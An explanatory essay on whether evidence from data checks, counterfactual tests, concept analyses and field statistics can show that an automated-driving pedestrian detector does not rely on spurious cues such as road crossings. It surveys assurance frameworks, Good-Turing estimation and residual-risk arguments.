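Removing a concept's direction can also damage useful features. The direction for "crossing" may overlap with the one for striped clothing or for bright ground that makes dark shoes visible. If the detector misses more people after the removal, this overlap may be the cause, rather than reliance on crossings. As a control, the team could remove an equally strong direction for an unrelated concept, such as a parked bicycle, and compare how many more people the detector misses in each case.

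### Concept analysis as safety evidence

Gesina Schwalbe, a researcher who worked at the automotive supplier Continental, has been developing concept analysis for safety arguments since at least 2020. That year, Schwalbe and Schels proposed ways to enforce concepts in a network as part of the argument for ISO 26262. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, another 2020 paper by Schwalbe and co-authors breaks down the safety requirements for a neural network, provides a template for the argument and applies it to pedestrian detection.

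Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, regards body parts as essential for checking whether a pedestrian detector is logically plausible. The paper suggests three kinds of evidence: how well a probe locates a body part, whether related parts have similar vectors, and how much the output depends on them. If a detector's layers contained no usable information about legs or arms, an assessor would have good reason to ask what the detector was using to find people.

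The method builds on Net2Vec, which applies the same small probe at every position in a layer to produce a mask showing where the concept is. Analysts score the mask from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true mask. The original version scored below 0.05 on body parts, a score that a mask covering the entire image could also achieve. Schwalbe changed the training procedure and obtained much better masks for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in three networks. The best results came from Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector.

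Schwalbe then tested whether the detector represents near and distant people differently, which could make it miss one group. Probes trained on people of a single size had vectors similar to those trained on all sizes, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the best layers (1 means the same direction). The vectors for the smallest people differed most. Schwalbe concluded that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size.

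This is useful but limited evidence about a possible weakness. The study left out people shorter than about a fifth of the image's height. In a square image with a 40-degree field of view, that excludes a person 1.7 metres tall who is more than about 12 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a second, so the people it must brake for are mostly further away. The study also measured the body-part masks, not whether the detector found the people.

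### Does using body parts rule out using the background?

A developer might argue that the detector uses legs and heads, so it does not use the crossing. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a detector can add up evidence from both. Suppose it reports a person at 5 points or more, and a crossing adds 2 points:

| | Head and torso | Legs | Total without crossing | Total with crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
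| Daylight | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Dusk | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The detector is sensitive to legs in all four cases, and a TCAV test for "leg" would give the maximum score. The detector still misses the person who is not on a crossing at dusk.

The evidence that it uses legs may also be less clear than it looks, because a probe can use the background too. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested this for more than 50 concepts in seven networks, including two object detectors. They trained probes on ordinary photographs, pasted the test objects onto new backgrounds and measured the overlap of the masks. Their "road" category consisted of crosswalks and highways. The figures below compare the overlap on those backgrounds with the overlap on random ones:

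| Concept | One vector trained on all images | Average of vectors trained on single images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3% | +1.9% |
| Car | −6.8% | −2.5% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −5.3% |

For people, the effect of the road was small and its direction depended on the method. The effect was larger for street signs, even though they normally appear on streets. The masks for people were 7–11% worse against machinery.

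Schwalbe and colleagues also trained probes on objects with random backgrounds. If the new probe no longer does worse on roads, the original problem came from the images used to define the concept; otherwise, the network's representation may be the cause. The person probes improved markedly with random backgrounds, so a team should not define "person" or "leg" only with pictures of people in their usual surroundings. The remedy takes little work, since one new background per image and one late layer were enough to reveal the main effects. The study covers whole objects, not body parts, and does not establish whether a biased probe indicates real detection failures.

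### Can explanations reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known spurious cues and checked whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

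To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, they called it "spurious". A "normal" model had to switch fewer than 10% for each of the three cues. They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of model.

Four attribution methods gave these results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The figures measure how visually similar two maps are, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0.

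| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model ignored it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could raise a false alarm. In the last row, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which the paper's scale counts as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. For the blurred background, no attribution method was reliable.

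TCAV did better when the researchers named the cue. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but it was poor at detecting reliance on the blur even when they tested for it explicitly. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as particular joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median answers for the spurious models:

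| Explanation shown | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had received a warning and also saw TCAV scores rejected the model. For a safety case, this suggests that TCAV could help check whether a model relies on a crossing that is already on the cue list. It may help less with a rendering artefact around simulated pedestrians, which is more like the blur.

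*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this negative result is. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. But if an explanation differs between a model that relies on a spurious cue and a normal one, the team still has to work out which cue is responsible.

### The impossibility theorems

A mathematical result raises a more basic doubt about attribution maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have:

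- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

An input can have zero attribution even when a detector's score depends on it. For example, a detector's only input might be the brightness of a crossing's stripes, which is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in a black baseline image. By completeness, the attribution is the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Detector A gives the pedestrian a score of 0.9 at every brightness, so its attribution is zero. Detector B also gives 0.9 at both 0 and 0.8, so its attribution is zero too, but its score is only 0.3 at 0.7, and it would miss the pedestrian if the paint were slightly worn.

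Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist very generally. Suppose a user decides from the attribution alone whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising a model that is, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing a model that isn't. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

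The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Simple gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on the five tabular datasets, but all the methods came close to guessing on the three image datasets. These experiments examined single pixels in small images, however, so the results may not hold for a crossing, which covers a whole region.

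The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients, which correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, or to concept vectors. Integrated Gradients can even be made exact for the crossing by using the same photograph without the crossing as the baseline. Pixels that are the same in both images then receive zero attribution, and the attributions of the other pixels add up to the difference between the detector's scores for the two images. But the team could get that difference by running the detector on both images, which is a counterfactual test.

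Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely and evaluating the model repeatedly. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a team has to change the crossing as a whole rather than pixel by pixel.

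*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a theorem about ranking strongly correlated features. If equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. The rankings from the driving models in *Rashomon in the Streets* hardly agreed, which suggests that such conflicts occur in practice. A safety case can therefore cite a ranking only for the trained model from which it was computed.

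### What newer methods change

TCAV needs someone to name the concept, so it could not help with unknown cues. Methods that discover concepts automatically partly remove this limitation. Early versions cut images into segments and grouped similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues note that this approach would find the hospital tag but not the blur, because the blur is not a segment.

*ConceptScope* searches for cues with a sparse autoencoder, and *SPELUNKA* does so with captions. These searches examine a dataset and a pretrained model, so they don't establish which cues a finished pedestrian detector uses.

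A team could train a sparse autoencoder on the detector's activations. It could then switch off one feature at a time, count how many more pedestrians the detector misses, and look at the images that activate the most important features. This would both find concepts and measure their effect on detections. But an autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and the part it leaves out could still contain a spurious cue. A single concept may also be spread over several features, so that switching off any one of them has little effect.

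### Three possible roles in a safety case

These methods are best suited to finding candidate cues. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because the team can check each candidate with counterfactual pairs. A kerb that is highlighted in many attribution maps, or an autoencoder feature for bus shelters, is a good enough reason to add that cue to the cue list. The safety case should record how many candidates the search produced and how many the tests confirmed.

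They can also support a claim about a named cue, if the team includes controls. An invented entry might read:

"The team tested the detector on 2,000 people on crossings. They removed the directions that represent crossings from three layers until new probes were right at most 55% of the time. The detector then missed 4 people it had found before. Removing equally strong directions for parked bicycles caused 3 misses."

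This would strengthen a counterfactual test result that shows no reliance on crossings, because it suggests the result does not depend on the particular crossings in the test images. As with counterfactual tests, the team should first check the analysis on a detector trained to rely on crossings. Where the two kinds of evidence conflict, the counterfactual test should normally take precedence. Kim and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues themselves established what their models relied on by adding or removing the cue and observing the output.

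Neither concept analyses nor attribution maps can prove that a detector uses no spurious cues. An analyst can test only the concepts that someone has named or a search has found, and a cue may take a form that a linear probe cannot detect. In the experiments with blurred backgrounds, the researchers had planted the cue and tested for it by name, but the concept scores still did not reliably reveal it.

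## Can all the evidence together be sufficient?

Data checks, counterfactual tests and concept analyses each leave gaps. How the safety case combines them determines whether any gaps remain, so it helps to write the whole argument down.

### The assembled argument

For the pedestrian detector, the top claim could read:

"On city streets in daylight, the model detects at least 95% of pedestrians who are on the vehicle's planned path, within 40 metres and at least half visible. This holds with and without each cue on the cue list, and the risk from cues not on the list is tolerable."

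Five subclaims support it. Each has at least one defeater, and the last column gives evidence that would answer it.

| Subclaim | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue list: it contains the hazardous cues that a competent search would find | The search missed a cue, such as a rendering artefact | Planted artificial cues that the search finds, and failures in new cities that the list explains |
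| Data: recall on verification data is at least 95% with and without each cue | The cue labels are wrong, or two cues matter only in combination | An audit of randomly chosen labels, and separate recall figures for pairs of cues |
| Paired tests: removing a listed cue loses at most 1% of pedestrians | The edits left traces of the cue, or the test used only easy scenes | Control edits, a detector trained to rely on the cue, and a count of rejected pairs in each condition |
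| Concept evidence: removing the internal signal for a listed cue loses hardly any detections | The information survives in a form that the probes cannot read | The same analysis on a detector known to rely on the cue |
| Residual risk: the rest of the vehicle catches enough of the misses that unlisted cues cause | The second sensor fails in the same places as the camera | A joint miss rate, measured where the camera is weakest |

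The concept evidence is the least important of the five. Explanations can fail to reveal even a planted cue, so the team should structure the argument to hold even if an assessor rejects this row.

An argument can also fail because its claims do not together imply its conclusion. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates a small argument about a pedestrian detector into formal logic and checks it with a theorem prover. The detector's boxes sometimes cut off part of a person, so the developers make every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, the largest corrections that any box in the training data needed. The argument's premises are that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled box in the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. Its conclusion is that the enlarged boxes cover every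 pedestrian on the road.

The conclusion did not follow, because the proof also needed a premise that the human-drawn labels cover the actual pedestrians, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Cheng and colleagues point out that an assessor could have been 100% confident in both original premises without having a valid proof. They conclude that a confidence figure calculated by combining the evidence in such a diagram is only an upper bound.

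They also had to read "faithfully represent" extremely strongly, to mean that whatever holds for the detector on the training data also holds on the road. A detector that relies on crossings violates that premise. The premise most likely to go unstated in the assembled argument is that the cue list is complete. The top claim doesn't need this premise because it treats unlisted cues separately, as a matter of risk.

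### Where to record the doubts

In GSN, engineers can attach doubts to particular steps using assurance claim points. An assurance claim point is a mark on a link in the diagram that refers the reader to a separate confidence argument. This keeps the reasons for trusting the link separate from the main argument's reasons for thinking the detector safe. Engineers can mark the link from a claim to its subclaims, context, or evidence.

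In the pedestrian case, one mark would go on the link from the paired-test subclaim to the test report, with a confidence argument covering the control edits and the independence of the pairs. Another would go on the link from the top claim to the cue list, with a confidence argument describing the search. Salay and colleagues summarise a similar, earlier pattern by Picardi and co-authors, in which confidence arguments give the reasons why the test data, the trained model and the safety requirements support each claim about the machine-learning component.

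Separating the confidence arguments from the main argument keeps the main argument readable. But a busy reader can then easily skip the confidence argument for the cue list, which will usually be the weakest of them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates written for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, put doubts in the main diagram instead. They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a paired test in which the detector loses 5% of pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as discovering that the crossing labels are unreliable. The team has to repair the detector or weaken the claim to answer a rebutting defeater, but better evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting one.

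The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a pattern for doubt that the statistics leave out. The team starts with a claim and its statistical confidence, for example that the loss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. It then lists the other reasons for doubt, such as flawed edits, and works out how much confidence remains. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how to calculate the remaining confidence as very much a research topic. In many cases, they expect engineers to argue in words until no significant doubt remains. That can work for flawed edits, because control edits show how much damage the editing does, but no comparable control exists for a cue that nobody has thought of.

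### Eliminating doubts with Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses eliminative argumentation, in which developers look for defeaters, or reasons why the system might be unsafe, and try to refute them. They must either address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the safety judgement.

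A team could come close to that goal for the claim about the crossing. After thousands of clean pairs, tests on several road surfaces and good mid-block recall in three cities, it would be hard to name a plausible discovery that would reverse the conclusion. A claim about every cue is easier to overturn, because a single video of the detector missing people beside a certain type of bus shelter would be enough. Under Assurance 2.0, the safety case must therefore keep the possibility of unlisted cues as a residual risk, with an estimate of its size and the name of whoever accepted it.

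Chen and colleagues note that the framework has no standard way of breaking a claim down, so a team can't easily tell whether it has considered all the relevant defeaters. They add that measuring confidence and managing leftover doubt remain difficult. They propose dividing development into three phases and examining each step under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. A team might then add lens flare to the cue list under "machine" and a habit of the labelling staff under "measurement". The headings make the search for cues more systematic but can't show that it is complete.

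### Burton's causal model

Burton's causal model explains why a safety case needs several kinds of evidence. It follows a failure from its cause, such as limited training data, through a wrong output to an unsafe action that nothing downstream prevents. Burton sorts the evidence into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate, such as recall on verification data
- evaluation of particular insufficiencies, which would include paired tests and concept analyses
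- measures during operation, such as a second sensor or a plausibility check
- measures during design, such as better training data or a narrower ODD

According to Burton, no category of evidence would typically be sufficient by itself, but results in one can strengthen the assumptions behind another. For example, recall on a sample of images predicts recall on the road better if the team knows what causes the misses, and paired tests help to identify those causes. Even with all the evidence, the inference that the failure rate is acceptable remains inductive. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible.

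Burton's worked example is also a pedestrian detector. Its table of causes links spurious correlations in the training data to false positives, with run-time checks as a countermeasure. Reliance on crossings mainly causes false negatives, which are harder to catch. A run-time check can reject an implausible box that the detector returns, but when the detector misses someone, there is no box to check. Burton notes that some kinds of false negative may have no effective countermeasure during operation, which makes it more important to address them in the design.

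### The shared cue list

Several kinds of evidence look stronger than one, and they are, provided that they can fail separately. Suppose a data check, a paired test and a concept analysis each miss a listed hazardous cue 10% of the time, independently of one another. All three then miss it with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But all three start from the cue list. If 5% of hazardous cues are not on the list, and none of the checks can detect them, the share of hazardous cues that escape is

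0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the list. The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Hazardous cues that escape |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth independent check that also misses 10% | 5.0% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three checks | 5.0% |
| Halve the share of cues that are unlisted | 2.6% |

The three checks are unlikely to be fully independent either, since they may all use the same labels. If faulty labels cause all three checks to miss the same 2% of the listed cues, the share that goes undetected rises to about 7.0%.

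The 5% is invented, and the three checks cannot reveal the true figure. The checks would be expected to agree whether the list was complete or had a serious gap. An assessor who sees three clean results should therefore ask how many separate searches produced the list before asking for a fourth test.

Some evidence does not depend on the cue list, such as recall in a city where the team collected no training data, or an automatic search of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates, and a team could have outside experts examine its cue list in the same way. Misses on the road are further evidence, and the team can also use them to estimate how much is still missing from the list.

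### Estimating what nobody has listed

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for a problem that ecologists also face. After recording many animals, how likely is it that the next one will belong to a species not yet seen? The Good-Turing estimate is

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of animals recorded and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once.

For the detector, failures correspond to animals and cues to species. If the team has traced 400 failures to cues, and 6 of those cues appear only once, the estimate is 6/400, so about 1.5% of further such failures should involve a new cue. This is because, if we set aside each of the 400 failures in turn, its cue is missing from the other 399 in exactly 6 cases.

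The calculation is trivial, but its assumptions are demanding:

- The failures are independent, and later ones will come from the same conditions. Four hundred failures from ten drives contain much less information.
- The failures come from ordinary driving. If they come from tests of the listed cues, they can't reveal what the list lacks.
- Analysts identify the cues correctly. If they attribute every puzzling miss to a familiar cue, the number seen once falls to zero, and so does the estimate.
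- The detector stays the same. Suppose the team removes its dependence on a few common cues that caused 350 of the 400 failures, and nothing else changes. New cues would then account for about 12% of the failures that remain, because 6 is 12% of 50.

The answer also depends on how analysts divide up cues. If they count "bus shelter with a poster" and "bus shelter without a poster" separately, more cues will appear only once. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it.

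With only 400 failures, the estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case mean squared error at slightly over 0.6/*n*, which here corresponds to a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points, more than twice the estimate itself. A standard upper bound of the kind that Li and colleagues use for comparison is about 27% at 95% confidence. These figures allow for the least favourable distribution of cues, and the actual distribution may be more favourable. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, explain why the method works particularly well for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare items together make up a substantial share. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* reports that newer estimators had a substantially smaller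 error than Good-Turing in over 93% of runs, when there were at least as many samples as classes.

Converting a share of failures into a risk requires the number of encounters. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, the chance that an encounter produces a failure with a new cue is about 6 in 100,000. A safety case can compare that figure with a limit, although the figure does not reflect that a long miss at 10 metres is more serious than a brief one at 40 metres.

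The algorithm by Li and colleagues produces an upper bound on this second kind of figure. As with paired tests, an ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if the developer keeps testing until the result is good enough. Their bound remains valid however often the developer checks the results. In tests on records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than an ordinary Good-Turing bound that is valid for only one check. A fleet operator could use it if encounters in the test drives are independent and resemble those after release. The method can also handle test conditions that differ from later use in a known way.

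Good-Turing methods are already used in related fields. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies them to automated software tests. If a test campaign has exposed no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that the next generated input will expose one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to machine learning to estimate how much of a system's use falls into states with no examples or too few for reliable predictions. This suits the present problem because a cue can appear in the data, say in three examples, and still be untested.

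Good-Turing seems to be rare or absent in published work on ISO 21448. The closest method is probably the one in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), which uses the coupon collector's problem. The problem is to find how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a set, and here the pictures are categories of traffic scenario. With enough recorded scenarios, the method can establish at a stated confidence that the data include every category above a chosen frequency. About 3,000 independent scenarios give a 95% chance of recording one particular category that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If there could be 1,000 such categories, about 9,900 scenarios are enough to record them all with the same confidence. Unlike Good-Turing, the method does not estimate how much traffic belongs to categories below the chosen frequency.

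A team can also shrink the unknown part by studying its failures. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) treats an excess of unexplained failures as evidence of an unlisted triggering condition. If the listed conditions explained everything, statistical tests at the 5% level would flag about 5 of every 100 comparisons by chance, so a scene with many more flags is worth investigating. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) applied this approach to vehicle detection with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The experts' model had included causes such as occlusion, reflection and weather, and the search for unlisted conditions added traffic density.

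### Claiming tolerable risk instead

The developer can also argue that the remaining risk is low enough, instead of claiming that the model relies on no spurious cues. ISO 21448 takes this approach. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. A scenario with a pedestrian beside a spurious cue that the developer has not listed belongs to the unknown hazardous group.

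The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no concrete thresholds, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that several of the standard's definitions, including that of a triggering condition, depend on the term "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines. The standard also treats the probability of meeting a triggering condition as part of the overall risk without formally defining that quantity. A team that claims tolerable risk therefore has to define what it is measuring, for example collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres.

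Salay and colleagues provide a structure for such a claim. Their top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It breaks down into how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the perception errors that matter occur in it, and how often those errors lead to a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied this structure, with numbers, to one scenario. It assumed that the scenario arises every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h is 80 times an hour. It estimated a misperception rate of 23% and cautiously counted every hazardous misperception as a crash. The result is about 18 crashes an hour, even after the study had excluded two of ten clusters of conditions from the ODD. No manufacturer could release a vehicle with that rate, but the calculation shows which of the three factors needs work.

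#### A second sensor

A second sensor can detect the pedestrians the camera misses, but only if the two sensors tend to fail in different situations. In the next example, 80% of pedestrians are on crossings and the rest are mid-block, and the car brakes if either sensor detects the person. The camera misses 1% of people on crossings and 20% of those mid-block, which is 4.8% overall. The example compares two versions of the second sensor, each of which also misses 4.8% of people overall.

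| | On crossings | Mid-block | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Both miss, if the second sensor ignores crossings | 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| Both miss, if the second sensor relies on crossings as the camera does | 0.01% | 4.0% | 0.81% |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 0.23% in both cases. If the sensors share the cue, this is too low by a factor of 3.5, even if their misses are independent once the location is known, which is the assumption behind the table.

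Adding a different kind of sensor doesn't guarantee that the detectors rely on different cues. If developers train a lidar detector on the same drives as the camera detector, it could also learn to rely on the lowered kerbs and signal posts at crossings. It is safer to pair the camera detector with a simple rule that makes the car brake for any solid object above a certain height in its path, because the rule doesn't need to recognise a person. The car will also brake for some harmless objects, so the team has to count those cases too.

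In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee of the supplier Bosch likewise recommend redundant parts with diverse uncertainties, and a safety analysis that looks for common causes. They think redundancy can hardly cope with dangers that nobody has imagined, because engineers can build in only the knowledge they have. They consider observation during use more suitable for these dangers.

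#### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the perception model while the car drives and can slow the car down. *Defensive Perception* (2023) estimates how well a network is performing from the network's own uncertainty. It runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. That could reveal unfamiliar weather or a road outside the ODD. It is less promising when a spurious cue is missing, because a detector that has learned to expect pedestrians only at crossings may miss a pedestrian elsewhere on every run, and the monitor would then measure no variation.

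Where the detector has a known weakness, such as low recall beside parked cars, the car can slow down. Burton suggests judging such measures by diagnostic coverage, the share of hazardous errors that they catch. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a monitor catches 90% of those misses, the system still misses 0.1% of pedestrians. The team must measure that 90% on misses caused by the spurious cue, because a monitor that catches 90% of misses in fog may catch none beside a bus shelter.

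#### Field monitoring

ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after release, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A car cannot directly log the people its detector misses, but late detections can reveal some of these misses. If the detector first finds a person at 12 metres, and the recording shows that the person was in plain view from 40 metres, the detector missed them for 28 metres. Sudden braking and disagreements between sensors are also worth recording.

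Engineers can then compare the locations of these misses with the cue list and add new cues. The same records supply the failures for a Good-Turing estimate, though they will include people whom every sensor missed throughout only if another source, such as a collision report, reveals them. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, argue that a manufacturer must keep updating the safety argument after deployment. For the pedestrian detector, this means reopening the cue-list subclaim whenever field data reveal an unlisted cue.

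There may be too many rare cues to find this way. Suppose 100 unlisted cues each cause one dangerous miss per million encounters. Together they cause one per 10,000, but fixing any one of them reduces the total by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous ones for high confidence could be too expensive.

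### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the most relevant field evidence. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the whole system, as Waymo operated it, was safer in that respect than human drivers in the same conditions.

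Waymo's crash record is weak evidence about what any one model uses to find pedestrians, because its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps. A camera model could rely heavily on crossings without affecting the crash record if lidar detected the people it missed. The record would then justify confidence in the combined system, but not the use of the same camera model in a car without lidar.

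The freeway incidents of the same month show that a system with an excellent overall record can still fail repeatedly in one type of situation. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars continued to run on city streets. Fortune's account does not establish whether perception, mapping or planning was at fault, so the incidents are not evidence of a spurious cue.

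Strigini (2021) points out that systematic failures, including those from imperfect machine learning, occur with high probability in specific situations. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticise arguments from field testing for assuming that failures are random and independent. Every car in a fleet has the same software defects, so if one misses pedestrians beside a new type of bus shelter, the others will too.

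The usual statistics also assume that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini states in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Each software update makes earlier miles weaker evidence about the current car. Even without updates, 270 million miles is too few to assess the rarest events. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) mentions a possible target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles. To support that target with 95% confidence from driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal event, more than 100 times the distance in Waymo's analysis.

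### Three positions on sufficiency

Hardly anyone has written about whether evidence on spurious cues can be sufficient, but researchers' positions on safety arguments imply different answers.

On one view, the evidence can be sufficient relative to a justified list of possible spurious cues. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, comes closest to this view, since it calls for sufficient evidence that stated requirements are met and a justification of those requirements. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also fit, because they allow engineers to stop once the remaining doubts are no longer significant. This view is attractive because an assessor can check the result. But the argument depends mostly on whether the list is justified, and a team that searched badly for cues may sincerely believe that it searched well.

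Others give reasons to think that no evidence could support a claim about every cue. Gansch and Adee hold that for autonomous systems in an open environment, uncertainty about things missing from the engineers' model can "never be completely disregarded". Adee repeats this in the later thesis. Gansch and Adee still want the safety case to show that the team has properly addressed this uncertainty. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly concludes that even testing that completely covers a set of scenarios leaves the residual risk unknown.

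A third group would say that a safety case is wrong to claim that the model does not rely on spurious cues. Salay and colleagues instead claim a limit on crashes caused by misperception, and many misperceptions are harmless. Loba and colleagues hold that incidents are inevitable, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Burton belongs partly in this group, because the acceptance criterion in the causal model is a failure probability, but also wants evidence about the causes of failure.

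The first two positions are compatible, since one concerns the listed cues and the other concerns all cues. The disagreement is over whether a claim of tolerable risk makes evidence about cues unnecessary. It would if a developer could measure the crash rate directly, but measuring the rate of the rarest crashes would take billions of miles, and the next software update would weaken the result. The developer therefore has to calculate the risk from smaller measurements, such as the miss rates of two sensors. In the crossing example, that calculation was wrong by a factor of 3.5 when both sensors relied on the same cue, so a developer who claims tolerable risk still has to find out which cues its sensors share.
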